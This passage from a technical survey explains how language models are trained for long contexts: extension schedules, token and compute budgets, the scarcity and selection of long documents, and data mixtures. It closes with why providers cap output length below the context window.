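Developers disagree about whether the sequence length has to rise gradually. *Apertus* describes doubling it in stages from 8K to 64K, with larger RoPE bases along the way, because a sudden increase could make training unstable. In each stage, the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change, started low and rose over the first 1.2 billion tokens. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano directly at 512K and saw no need for intermediate steps. That model has few attention layers, which may make the jump easier.

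DeepSeek's two recent training schedules show how much the choice of sequence length depends on the attention design. DeepSeek trained V4 on sequences of 4K tokens, then 16K, 64K and 1M. The Flash version used full attention for the first trillion tokens, and DeepSeek introduced sparse attention at 64K, after a short stage that trained the indexer. V4.1-Flash started at 64K with sparse attention and switched to 1M after 34 trillion of its 45 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reports no instability during that run. Because each token attended to only a few hundred entries, long sequences needed little more compute per token than short ones, so there was less to gain from starting at 4K.

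### How many tokens the extension takes

Developers devote very different numbers of tokens to long-context extension. Olmo 3 7B received 50 billion and Olmo 3 32B received 100 billion. *Olmo 3* also gives figures for other models: 100 billion for SmolLM3, 225 billion for Apertus, 400 billion for Kimi K2 (which may include training on short sequences), 800 billion for Llama 3.1 and 840 billion for DeepSeek V3.1. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 model received about 240 billion over four extension steps.

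At the low end, *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended the context window of a 7-billion-parameter model for images and text from 32K to 128K tokens, using only 5 billion training tokens. The model's average score on questions about long documents rose from 50.6 to 57.7, and it also did well at 256K and 512K. However, the training data also consisted of questions about long documents, so the test favored this method.

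These budgets count all the tokens in the stage, and many come from short documents. Only 34% of Olmo 3's extension data was long-context, and about 30% of Apertus's came from long web documents and books. Developers keep short documents in the mixture so that the model doesn't get worse at tasks with short inputs.

Comparing training budgets with results gives little guidance on how large a budget is needed. The table shows the budget *Olmo 3* gives for each model family and the scores it reports at 65K tokens on RULER, a set of retrieval and counting tasks.

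| Model | Extension budget (tokens) | RULER score at 65K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron Nano 2 9B | under 20 billion | 85.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 50 billion | 68.0 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 100 billion | 79.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 225 billion | 59.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 225 billion | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 800 billion | 86.9 |

Nvidia's model almost matched Llama 3.1 8B with less than a fortieth as many tokens, while Apertus did worst with more than ten times as many as Nvidia's. The models also differ in architecture, data and earlier training, so the table doesn't show that extra tokens don't help. Within a single recipe, they seem to. In the Olmo 3 experiments, a longer extension stage raised RULER scores, especially at the longest context lengths.

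Further training on long sequences may stop helping at some point. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that training on sequences of 1 million tokens ended after about 100 billion tokens because the loss was no longer improving. This isn't conclusive, since loss, like perplexity, can miss changes in long-range retrieval.

The spread is probably this wide because a pretrained model already has most of the necessary skills and only has to adapt them to greater distances. A few billion well-chosen tokens may therefore be enough for a large improvement. Developers who train on hundreds of billions may be gaining reliability, compensating for less suitable data, or using the same stage to improve the model in other ways.

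### The share of training compute

If a token in the extension stage costs r times as much as an ordinary one, the stage's share of training compute is

share = r × extension tokens / (ordinary tokens + r × extension tokens)

Olmo 3 7B's long-context extension stage used 50 billion tokens, which was 0.8% of the 6.05 trillion in its pretraining. Even if each token took twice the usual compute, the stage accounted for less than 2% of the total. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, 5% of them in its extension stage. At a context length of 128K tokens, the model does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic per token as it would without attention, so the stage took at most about 8% of the compute. The actual share was lower because part of the stage used shorter sequences.

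Apertus 1.5 allows a more direct estimate, because Xu and colleagues list the hours for each phase. Training started from the finished Apertus 1.0, and the figures below cover only the additional pretraining.

| Model | Extension, share of tokens | Extension, share of hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 6% | 17% (45 of 265) |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 10% | 15% (133 of 867) |

For the 8B model, the last step, at 262,144 tokens, took almost as many hours as the other three steps combined. Extending both models accounts for only about 3% of the total energy when the original training of Apertus 1.0 is included.

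DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is an exception to this pattern. About 11 trillion of its 45 trillion training tokens, nearly a quarter, came after the switch to 1M-token sequences. That is more than ten times the largest extension budget listed above, and it was practical because sparse attention kept r low.

With full attention, the training compute per token rises quickly with sequence length. For Llama 3 70B, it is about 10 times the 4K level at a million tokens and about 90 times at ten million. An extension stage of 100 billion tokens would therefore take as much compute as 1 trillion tokens at 4K if the sequences were a million tokens long, and 9 trillion if they were ten million. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, that would add 7% or 60% to the training compute. These estimates assume that each sequence is a single document. Packing shorter documents into each sequence and masking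 attention between them would take less compute, but would teach the model less about using distant text.

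## The shortage of long training documents

A developer who has the compute to train on million-token sequences still has to find text to fill them. Even *War and Peace*, at about 753,000 tokens, would leave a quarter of a 1M window empty. Most web pages are far shorter. According to *NExtLong* (2025), only 0.81% of 8 million documents sampled from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, had more than 8,192 tokens.

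### Long documents in public collections

*Olmo 3* describes a collection of scientific PDFs from the web, converted to text, which it calls the largest open collection for long-context research. The table shows how many of these documents exceed each length. The table omits about 680,000 other documents to which the Allen Institute for AI added synthetic questions.

| Longer than (tokens) | Documents | Tokens in these documents |
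| --- | --- | --- |
| 8K | 21.6 million | 605 billion |
| 16K | 8.9 million | 461 billion |
| 32K | 3.8 million | 346 billion |
| 64K | 1.5 million | 240 billion |
| 128K | 482,000 | 144 billion |
| 256K | 140,000 | 84 billion |
| 512K | 42,000 | 48 billion |
| 1M | 12,000 | 27 billion |

Each time the length doubles, the number of documents falls by a factor of about 2.4 at the short end and 3.5 at the long end. The supply was ample for Olmo 3's window of 65K tokens, because the 7-billion-parameter model's extension stage used only 17 billion tokens from the collection. But a 100-billion-token stage using only documents longer than a million tokens would have to repeat each one nearly four times.

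The longest texts also come from fewer kinds of sources. *M+* (2025) reports that in SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens, books make up 0.02% of documents between 4K and 8K tokens, 7% between 32K and 64K, and 41% between 64K and 128K. The researchers left out everything above 64K because it was mostly books and lacked variety. Legal and government texts could add some variety. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) describes a collection rich in patents and US federal documents. More than 200,000 of its documents exceed 100,000 tokens, but the median document has only 1,855.

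Long documents are even scarcer in languages other than English and in specialized subjects. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* describes a collection that was meant to have roughly equal numbers of tokens in nine length classes, from 4K to 1M. The German part had 2,523 documents in the 512K class but only 68 in the 1M class. The mathematics sources had two documents in the 128K class and none in the longer classes.

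Long documents with images are scarce too. Xu and colleagues fixed the amount of image data for each step of Apertus 1.5's extension. Long documents supplied 79% of that data at 32K tokens but only 34% at 131K, and shorter documents had to make up the rest. Wang and colleagues collected 1.5 million documents of 20 to 200 pages, but they averaged only 24 pages.

### Length and dependence

A long file may contain nothing that requires a long context. In a list of addresses or a collection of unrelated articles, a model can predict most tokens from the text just before them, and distant text doesn't help with the rest. Training on such a file gives the model little practice in using distant text.

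LongAttn, a selection method from 2025, uses attention scores to find texts with long-range dependence. It runs an existing model over each text and favors those where more attention goes to distant tokens. LongAttn works on texts of 32K tokens. It needs the full table of attention weights, which FlashAttention avoids storing, and at 128K tokens that table is sixteen times as large. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) leaves attention-based methods out of its comparison because they are hard to run at that length. High attention to a distant passage also doesn't prove that the passage improved the prediction.

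Other methods measure the improvement directly. One of them, LongPPL, predicts each token xᵢ twice, once from the full preceding text and once from only the last 4,096 tokens. In the version that Jia and colleagues used, xᵢ is a key token if

log p(xᵢ | full text) − log p(xᵢ | last 4,096 tokens) > 2

log p(xᵢ | full text) > −2

The first condition means the full text makes the token at least 7.4 times as probable. The second means the token's probability given the full text is above 13.5%, which excludes tokens that remain hard to predict.

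Suppose a novel names a ship in the first chapter and mentions it again 50,000 tokens later. If the model gives the name a probability of 1% from the nearby text and 60% from the full text, the name is a key token. The second word of a common phrase isn't a key token, because the model predicts it equally well from the nearby text alone. A document's score is the share of its tokens after the first 4,096 that are key tokens.

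By this measure, strong long-range dependence is rare. Jia and colleagues scored 3 million documents of at least 128K tokens. Only 7.2% had more than 3% key tokens, and 1.7%, or about 52,000 documents, had more than 5%. At 128K tokens each, those 52,000 documents hold 6.8 billion tokens.

### A controlled comparison of selection methods

Jia and colleagues at Tencent tested whether selecting such documents produces better models. Earlier studies used different models, data and budgets, which made their results hard to compare. The team therefore used the same model, Qwen2.5-3B, to test nine ways of choosing data, training it for 6 billion tokens at a context length of 128K with each. The candidate documents were books, scanned documents, manuals, academic papers and web pages, mostly in English and Chinese.

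One pipeline packed documents of any length into 128K-token sequences, and another drew long documents at random. Three used general signs of quality. Two of these chose documents by perplexity, and the third removed the texts that gzip compressed most and least. A sixth pipeline used a language model to classify pairs of distant fragments by whether the later one depended on the earlier.

The last three measure how much a model's predictions improve when it can see earlier text. LongFilter averages the improvement over all tokens, giving more weight to tokens the model predicts well with the full text. Prospector divides a document into blocks and tests how much an earlier block helps to predict a later one, with higher scores for blocks that are farther apart. The third pipeline, truncLongPPL, keeps documents with more than 5% key tokens and scores only the first 64K tokens to save time.

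The table shows average scores over three training runs. HELMET is a set of tests that includes retrieval, learning from examples and questions about long documents. Jia and colleagues used it to choose the settings for truncLongPPL and kept RULER for the final comparison.

| Training data | HELMET | RULER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| truncLongPPL | 55.6 | 81.3 |
| LongFilter | 53.4 | 79.7 |
| Prospector | 52.0 | 78.4 |
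| Random long documents | 51.1 | 78.0 |
| Packed documents | 50.3 | 76.8 |
| Language-model judge | 50.2 | 77.5 |
| gzip, middle 60% | 50.1 | 77.7 |
| Perplexity, middle 40% | 49.6 | 77.3 |
| Perplexity, top 40% | 47.4 | 75.4 |

Only the three methods based on improved prediction beat random selection. Packing was nearly as good as random long documents on short tests but scored 3.3 points lower on RULER at 128K. The advantage of truncLongPPL remained when Jia and colleagues restored the original proportions of books, papers and web pages, so it didn't come simply from choosing more of one kind of text.

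*Olmo 3* had reported that filters based on LongPPL were no better than gzip. Those filters removed the 20% of documents with the fewest key tokens, and in some versions also the 20% with the most. Jia and colleagues also found little difference from gzip when they kept only the middle 60%. The benefit seems to come from the small group of documents with the most key tokens. Removing the top 20% discards this group, while removing only the bottom 20% leaves it mixed in with many other documents.

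The gains were mainly in retrieval. On HELMET's recall test at 128K, the model trained on selected documents scored 83.5, compared with 62.8 for the model trained on random long documents. On questions about long documents, the two models' scores never differed by more than 1.1 points, and there was no consistent gain on RULER's counting and tracking tasks. This may be because the method selects documents in which distant text makes some tokens more predictable. Those tokens are often part of repeated names or phrases, and predicting them is close to a retrieval task.

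Selection also helped at 256K. With the same budget of 6 billion tokens, Qwen2.5-3B scored 67.1 on RULER at that length when trained on selected documents and 62.9 when trained on random long documents. Jia and colleagues then tried mixtures in which 34% of the tokens came from long documents. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10 billion tokens at 128K, and two larger models on 20 billion each at 256K. The scores below are RULER averages over all tested lengths, except where noted.

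| Model | Short documents only, packed | With random long documents | With selected long documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.2 | 78.6 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.7 | 85.6 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, at 256K only | 67.4 | 73.1 | 77.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 60.6 | 65.7 | 73.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, at 256K only | 43.7 | 53.1 | 55.9 |

After the two larger models were fine-tuned on long instructions, the advantage of selected over random documents shrank to 0.6–1.7 points on two other tests, LongBench v2 and MRCR. The study leaves out code repositories, and its largest model has only 8 billion parameters. Many of the detailed comparisons rest on one training run each. Scoring every candidate in full would take 10,000 to 100,000 hours on Nvidia's H20 chips. Scoring only the first half of the 128K span was 2.3 times as fast, with almost no loss in the results.

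### Mixing long and short documents

A model trained only on long documents can be worse at using them than one trained on a mix of long and short documents. In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) extended Llama 3 8B from 8K to 64K tokens, varying the share of long data and training on 5 billion tokens in each test. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the models performed best on long-context tasks when 60% of the data was long, and clearly worse when all of it was. Performance on short tasks fell steadily as the share of long data rose.

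The harm appeared only after fine-tuning. Before that, retrieval scores were higher with more long data. Perplexity on books kept improving as the share of long data rose to 100%, so a developer who watched only perplexity would have chosen the wrong mixture. Gao and colleagues suspect that a model specialized in long text is a poor starting point for general fine-tuning.

The quality of the short documents also mattered. When all of them, 40% of the training data, came from FineWeb-Edu, the average long-context score was 53.0, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 44.7 to 39.4. With a mixture of web pages, encyclopedia articles, papers, mathematics and instructions instead, the scores were 54.6 and 46.6.

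Later work supports mixing but not the 60% share. In tests for *Olmo 3*, a mixture with 66% long data lowered short-task performance by 2.5 points, compared with 0.8 points for a mixture with 34%. Jia and colleagues varied the share for Qwen2.5-3B and measured HELMET scores before fine-tuning.

| Share of long data | Random long documents | Selected long documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 34% | 50.7 | 55.3 |
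| 50% | 51.6 | 55.4 |
| 66% | 50.0 | 54.4 |

The choice of documents made a difference of about four points, and the share made a difference of less than two. The 34% mixture contained only 3.4 billion long tokens but did about as well as the earlier run with 6 billion long tokens and no short data.

### Substitutes for long documents

The simplest substitute for a long document is several short ones joined together. Packing them at random, without masking attention between them, trains a model to handle distant positions and ignore irrelevant text, but not to connect distant passages.

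Researchers have tried to create connections by joining related documents. NExtLong splits a document into chunks and inserts similar but irrelevant passages between them, so the model has to link the chunks across the inserted text. It produced sequences of up to 512K tokens from documents mostly under 8K. Other methods order documents by topic or add a retrieved passage only when it makes an uncertain token easier to predict. All of these methods produce texts that no one would write, and a model may learn to skip inserted passages rather than follow a long argument.

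Code repositories are a more natural source of long documents. Single code files are rarely long, but Gao and colleagues joined all the files in each repository and obtained 99 billion tokens in sequences of at least 64K, compared with 33 billion from SlimPajama's books. A program often uses a function defined in another file, so a model has to recall exact names across long distances. Gao and colleagues left the files in arbitrary order, which tends to increase those distances.

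| Long data (60% of the mixture) | Recall | Learning from examples | Summarization | Average of six categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repositories | 99.2 | 61.2 | 36.2 | 52.3 |
| Books | 94.9 | 72.2 | 37.7 | 53.8 |
| Half of each | 96.0 | 73.9 | 37.9 | 54.6 |

Training on repositories produced nearly perfect recall but was much worse than training on books at teaching a model to learn a task from examples in the prompt. The even mixture had the best average.

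A developer can also insert questions into long documents. A language model can write them, but it may not be able to read the whole document reliably. For Olmo 3, a program therefore divided each document into sections of 8K to 32K tokens and found the most characteristic terms in each. An older model, OLMo 2 32B, then wrote tasks from these terms and short excerpts. Some tasks ask how often certain words occur in the section. Others combine excerpts about one term into a quiz, a debate or a summary. Training on documents with these tasks gave higher RULER scores than training on the original documents alone. However, RULER includes counting tasks, so part of the gain may come from practice on similar questions. Each task also covers only one section, which limits how far back the answer can be.

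Apertus 1.5 used similar counting questions, along with tasks that required the model to restore the order of a document's shuffled sections or find an invented fact among similar ones. Xu and colleagues used ten formats for the counting and ordering tasks so that the model couldn't rely on a fixed phrasing. A program can check all the answers, but they are very short. At 262K tokens, the model was trained to predict only about 0.05% of the tokens in these examples. The 8-billion-parameter model therefore processed 4.9 billion tokens to learn from about 2.4 million tokens of answers.

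*How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (Veselka, 2026) compared five kinds of training data by removing one at a time. Restoring the text of a missing page mattered most, followed by reordering shuffled pages, retrieval, ordinary long text and counting. Removing any of them lowered the score, which suggests that one type of synthetic task is not enough.

Records of AI agents at work are another kind of long text. An agent reads files, runs programs and corrects its mistakes, so its later steps often depend on results from much earlier. According to Jia and colleagues, the Chinese model GLM-5 was trained on synthetic agent records, repositories and filtered long documents as its window grew to 200K tokens. Their own comparison doesn't include agent records, so it doesn't show how much those records contribute.

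Much of the length of these records may be program output that no later step uses. If the agent overlooked something early on, a model trained on its record also learns to overlook it, unless a program checks the result. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues preferred records whose steps had been verified by running them, but only about 30,000 of their 3.7 million fine-tuning examples were conversations with three or more turns.

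### Training beyond the evaluated length

Studies disagree about whether a model needs training texts longer than the inputs it will receive. Gao and colleagues trained their final model on 20 billion tokens in 64K-token sequences and another 20 billion in 512K-token sequences, and found that the longer sequences improved results even on tests at 32K and 64K. If this holds generally, a developer who wants a reliable 1M-token window needs documents well over a million tokens long, which are the scarcest kind.

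Veselka found the opposite for models that read pages as images. The training had one stage with documents of up to 104 pages and another with documents of up to 336 pages, or 344K tokens. In three experiments with models of 24 and 32 billion parameters, training only on the stage with shorter documents beat training on both stages by 1.4 to 3.0 points on a combined score for visual documents. The shorter documents were closer in length to those in the tests. Wang and colleagues also chose moderately long documents of 32 to 50 pages for their final recipe, over a set where 84% of examples had at least 100K tokens.

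The studies differ in starting model and type of training as well as length. Gao and colleagues continued pretraining a model that started with an 8K window, so it may still have been learning to connect distant parts of a text. In Veselka's three experiments, the models could already process long inputs and were fine-tuned on questions and answers. Longer training texts may help a model learn to process long inputs but do little once it can.

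### How much long data a model needs

Training results, as well as document counts, support the view that long data is the main constraint. In the mixtures that Jia and colleagues tested, replacing a third of the short documents with selected long ones raised RULER scores at 256K by 10 points for Qwen3-8B and 12 for Olmo 3 7B. Neither packing short documents nor using general quality filters could provide these gains. The supply of useful long documents may also be much smaller than the total count. If only 1.7% are useful, about 200 of the 12,000 documents over a million tokens in the Olmo 3 collection would qualify, though the rate may differ for such long texts.

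The other view is that a model learns most of the relevant skills from short text and needs only modest training at greater lengths. Gao and colleagues' model outperformed Llama 3.1 8B on most long-context tasks with 5% as much long-context training. Veselka's model reached almost the same visual score after 1 billion tokens as after 10 billion, although its HELMET score rose from 40.4 after 1 billion to 46.0 after 10 billion and 51.7 after 100 billion. Training on visual documents alone raised the HELMET score from 37 to 48.5, which suggests that the skill isn't tied to one kind of data.

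The evidence from fine-tuning is mixed. Gao and colleagues needed only short instructions for fine-tuning, and long synthetic ones didn't improve their results. Xu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and preference training improved long-context scores without any long documents. But their main fine-tuning stage, with sequences of 16,384 tokens, had weakened long-context retrieval, and they had to add a stage with longer examples to restore it. Skills learned on short text may carry over to long text, but extensive training on short text can also weaken a model's long-context ability.

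The second view better fits the results up to about 256K tokens, at least for retrieval. A few billion well-chosen tokens produce most of the gain, and public collections contain that many. Developers have also trained at a million tokens despite the scarcity. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash processed about 11 trillion tokens in sequences of that length, roughly 400 times as many as the Olmo 3 collection has in documents longer than that. Most of those sequences must have consisted of shorter texts, unless DeepSeek has a much larger private supply.

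A shortage of long training documents is more likely to limit performance on tasks that combine evidence from many parts of a text. Selecting better documents did little to improve counting, tracking or answering questions about long documents, even at 128K tokens. None of these experiments compared training data at a million tokens, where natural examples are rare and synthetic tasks cover only a few skills. Belcak and colleagues suggest letting agents search files and read selected parts within a 16K window. Claude Opus 4.5's recall on RULER rose from 62.5% to 95.7% when it worked this way. This approach works when a task can be divided into small searches, but it doesn't teach a model to connect many distant passages at once.

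## Why output limits are lower than context windows

Claude Fable 5.2 has a context window about eight times as large as its output limit. Providers cap output below the context window because generating text ties up hardware for a long time and because models get little training on very long responses. The architecture doesn't explain the gap, since the same layers process input and output tokens.

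### How the ratio has changed

Google's early long-context models had a much larger gap between input and output limits. A December 2025 revision of Google's Gemini 2.5 report lists an input limit of 2M tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro, where the first version listed 1M. The output limit was 8K, so the 2M input limit was about 250 times as large. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview* lists an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens and an output limit of 65,536 for that model, a ratio of 16 to 1.

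Google dropped the lower output cap with Gemini 4. According to a report from the Chinese news site DoNews, *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026), Gemini 4 Argon can generate up to 1,048,576 tokens, though input, reasoning and answer share a window of that size.

The Claude figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Models overview*.

| Model | Year | Input limit or window | Output limit | Ratio |
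| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 2M | 8K | 250 to 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 1M | 8K | 125 to 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 200K | 32K | 6 to 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 200K | 64K | 3 to 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 1,048,576 | 65,536 | 16 to 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2026 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 (shared) | 1 to 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 1M | 128K | 8 to 1 |

Anthropic's ratio of context window to output limit is higher now than it was for Claude Sonnet 4, because the window has grown fivefold while the output limit has only doubled. The two limits depend on different factors, so the ratio is only a rough guide to either.

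### The time it takes to write

Because decoding is sequential, the total wait for a response is roughly

time ≈ time to first token + output tokens / tokens per second

*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Opus 5 generates 52.8 tokens per second. At that speed, a 128,000-token response takes about 40 minutes. The table shows the time for other lengths at 50 tokens per second and at 2.5 times that speed, the maximum in Anthropic's fast mode.

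| Output tokens | At 50 per second | At 125 per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,192 | 2.7 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 65,536 | 22 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 128,000 | 43 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 300,000 | 1.7 hours | 40 minutes |
| 1,048,576 | 5.8 hours | 2.3 hours |

By the earlier estimate, 64 GPUs could process a million-token prompt for Llama 3 70B in about a minute. Writing a million tokens at 50 per second takes more than 300 times as long. Adding GPUs helps much less with decoding, because each step has to wait for the one before it. Speculative decoding reduces the number of steps, but the time still grows in proportion to the length of the response.

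A response that takes 40 minutes is also awkward to deliver, because the customer's program has to keep a connection open throughout and a network failure near the end can waste most of the work. Batch jobs, in which requests are submitted in bulk and the results collected later, have no connection to maintain. According to Anthropic's guide *Batch processing*, this lets them go through more rounds of tool use on Anthropic's servers in one turn than ordinary requests can.

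### Memory held for an unknown time

A long response also ties up memory, because the server has to keep the request's growing key-value cache until the response is finished. If the prompt has p tokens and the response has n, the cache holds p + n/2 tokens on average during decoding. With c bytes per token in the cache and τ seconds per generated token, the request takes up

memory × time ≈ cτ(pn + n²/2)

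A longer response adds more tokens to the cache and takes longer to generate, so the memory its tokens use, multiplied by time, grows with the square of the response length. Suppose one request to Llama 3 70B has a prompt of 128,000 tokens and a response of 4,000, and another has a prompt of 4,000 and a response of 128,000. Both end with 132,000 tokens in the cache. At 50 tokens per second, the first uses about 0.9 gigabyte-hours of memory during decoding and the second about 16. An output limit therefore controls a request's memory use over time much more directly than an input limit of the same size.

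Response length is also unpredictable, so the simplest approach is for the server to reserve enough memory for the longest response each request allows. The server with eight H100s from the earlier example has 500 GB free for caches. It could fit 127 requests with 4,000-token prompts if it reserved space for 8,000 output tokens per request, but only 11 if it reserved space for 128,000, even if most of the responses were short.

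The serving program vLLM, introduced in 2023, avoids this waste by assigning memory in small blocks as the response grows. Its developers found that earlier systems used only 20% to 38% of their cache memory for actual tokens. But if many responses run long at once, the server can still run out of memory. It then has to interrupt some responses and either move their caches elsewhere or recompute them later.

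Prices partly reflect this. All of Anthropic's current models cost five times as much per output token as per input token, and TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) lists the same ratio for Google's model, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. With Claude Fable 5.2, the request with the long response would cost $5.15 and the one with the long prompt $1.18. That difference is much smaller than the difference in memory use, although the long prompt needs more computation during prefill.

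Anthropic's pricing is flat except for Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs five times as much for both input and output when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. Generating a token near the end of a 128,000-token response requires reading as large a cache as generating one after a 128,000-token prompt, but the higher rate applies only to long prompts. If other providers' costs behave similarly, the last part of a very long response is the least profitable, which gives them a reason to cap output length.

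Still, a provider could charge more for long responses, as OpenAI does for long prompts, instead of forbidding them. Cost alone therefore can't explain the limits.

### How fine-tuning sets the length of responses

Raising the output limit doesn't make a model write more. A model ends its response by generating an end marker, and it learns when to do so from fine-tuning examples. Most of these examples are short. People rarely write 10,000-word answers for a training set, and examples written by a model tend to be about as long as that model's usual responses.

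Bai, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this data in *LongWriter* (2024). They asked several leading models for articles of up to 30,000 words and found that the models rarely wrote more than about 2,000. They then fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on three versions of the same data, each with a different maximum response length.

| Longest response in the training data | Longest response from the model |
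| --- | --- |
| 500 words | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | about 1,800 words |

The three models had the same architecture and pretraining, so the fine-tuning data must have caused the difference. To obtain longer examples, the researchers had GPT-4o plan each article and write it section by section. After training on 6,000 of these examples, each 2,000 to 32,000 words long, the model could write more than 10,000 words in one response.

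Raising the output cap makes little difference by itself if the model tends to stop long before reaching it. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of ending its response after each 100-token paragraph. Its responses would average about 5,000 tokens, and the chance of one reaching 128,000 tokens would be 0.98^1280, or about 6 in a trillion. A real model's chance of stopping depends on the request and on what it has already written, but a model trained on few long responses has had little opportunity to learn when to continue.

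Newer models can have the same problem. In *Gemini 3 output limited to ~4k tokens instead of 65k*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes repeatedly asking Gemini 3 Flash for very long documents. Google's API listed an output limit of 65,536 tokens, but the responses ended at about 3,000, and the API reported that the model had stopped by itself. This is one user's test of a model from late 2025, but it is what one would expect from the *LongWriter* results.

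Another way to get long examples is to take a long text that a person has written and have a model write an instruction that the text could answer, as Pham, Sun and Iyyer did with 20,000 texts in 2024. Reinforcement learning needs no examples. In *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), Wu, Bai and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by scoring its responses for length, writing quality and structure. The model learned to write more than 10,000 tokens without fine-tuning on long responses.

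However, many users don't want longer responses. Google says Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026, resolves developers' complaints that its predecessor wrote too much. Anyone who trains a model to write at great length when asked also has to keep its other responses short.

### Long responses in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, so teaching it to produce long ones requires it to generate them first. DeepSeek-V4's pretraining includes million-token sequences, and the model processes each in one parallel pass because the text already exists. Generating a million-token response at 50 tokens per second would take the model more than five hours.

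DeepSeek's published account of training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 reasoning model, shows the time involved. Responses could have up to 32,768 tokens for most of the training and up to 65,536 after step 8,200. In each round, the model generated 8,192 responses, which were divided among 16 training steps. The run had 10,400 steps, or 650 rounds, and took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, an average of 18 minutes per round. At 50 tokens per second, a single response of 65,536 tokens would take 22 minutes to generate.

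The longest response in a round can hold up all the others. If the average response has 10,000 tokens and the longest has 65,536, and all of them start together and run at the same speed, a response of average length finishes about 15% of the way through the round. The GPUs then have less and less to do until the last response finishes. Doubling the maximum length can nearly double the duration of a round even if only a few responses use the extra space.

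One remedy is to divide long responses among several rounds of training, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did for its model Kimi k1.5 in 2025. The program stops any response that reaches a fixed number of tokens, saves it, and continues it in the next round. But the weights change between rounds, so different versions of the model write different parts of the same response.

Interruptions can also leave too many short responses in the training data. If a machine fails and the program restarts every unfinished response from the beginning, short responses are more likely to finish than long ones. The program can avoid this bias by saving the tokens generated so far and resuming from there.

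Cutting off responses at the maximum length during training can also penalize correct reasoning, because an ordinary scoring program counts a response as a failure if it hits the limit before reaching an answer. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University excluded these cut-off responses from the training signal. That change alone raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 30% to 36%.

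These costs give developers a reason to cap output length during training and to set the product's output limit near that cap. DeepSeek's first reasoning models fit this pattern. The 65,536 tokens allowed late in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training match the 64K limit DeepSeek later offered customers. Most companies don't publish the lengths they use in reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell how common this is.

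### Why reasoning models have higher limits

Output limits rose sharply when models began to reason at length before answering, because reasoning counts as output. According to Google, earlier Gemini models answered immediately, while the Gemini 2.5 models can spend tens of thousands of forward passes on reasoning. Each pass produces one token, so that much reasoning wouldn't have fit within the old limit of 8K tokens, which rose to 64K.

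Context window size did not determine the output limits of OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model released in 2025, had a window of about a million tokens and an output limit of 32,768. The reasoning model o1 had a window of 200,000 tokens but could generate 100,000.

DeepSeek-V3.2 is an even clearer case, because DeepSeek offered the same weights with two different output limits. In late 2025, the limit was 8K tokens with reasoning off and 64K with reasoning on, and the context window was 128K in both modes. The model could evidently generate 64K tokens, so the 8K limit was DeepSeek's choice.

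Reasoning also changed what models could do with the extra length. During DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the average response grew from a few hundred tokens to around 10,000, while the model's score on AIME problems rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Reinforcement learning had given the model practice at writing long responses, and the higher scores gave customers a reason to pay for them. This practice doesn't necessarily carry over to other kinds of writing, so a model that can reason for 50,000 tokens about a mathematics problem may still end a story after 3,000.

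### Whether long outputs degrade

Some researchers, notably Yann LeCun, have argued that errors must accumulate in long outputs. If each token has a probability e of being a mistake from which the response can't recover, then the probability that n tokens contain no such mistake is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 0.01% chance of introducing an error, a 1,000-token response is error-free about 90% of the time, but a 128,000-token response is error-free only about once in 360,000 attempts.

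The formula is correct, but it relies on the questionable assumptions that mistakes are independent, equally likely throughout and impossible to repair. Reasoning models often correct their mistakes, and many poor word choices have no effect on what follows. If a model repairs most of its mistakes, e can be far smaller than the rate at which it makes them.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how models' errors build up. They gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to look up words and keep a running total over many steps. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, even for models that made no mistakes at the start. When the researchers planted errors in the earlier answers, the models, including the larger ones, made more errors of their own.

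However, the planted errors had little effect on models that reasoned before each answer. Reasoning also let models complete many more steps in a single response, with Claude Sonnet 4 reaching 432 and GPT-5 more than 1,000. The experiment therefore supports LeCun's concern about models that answer immediately, but offers much less support for it in the reasoning models that now have 128K output limits.

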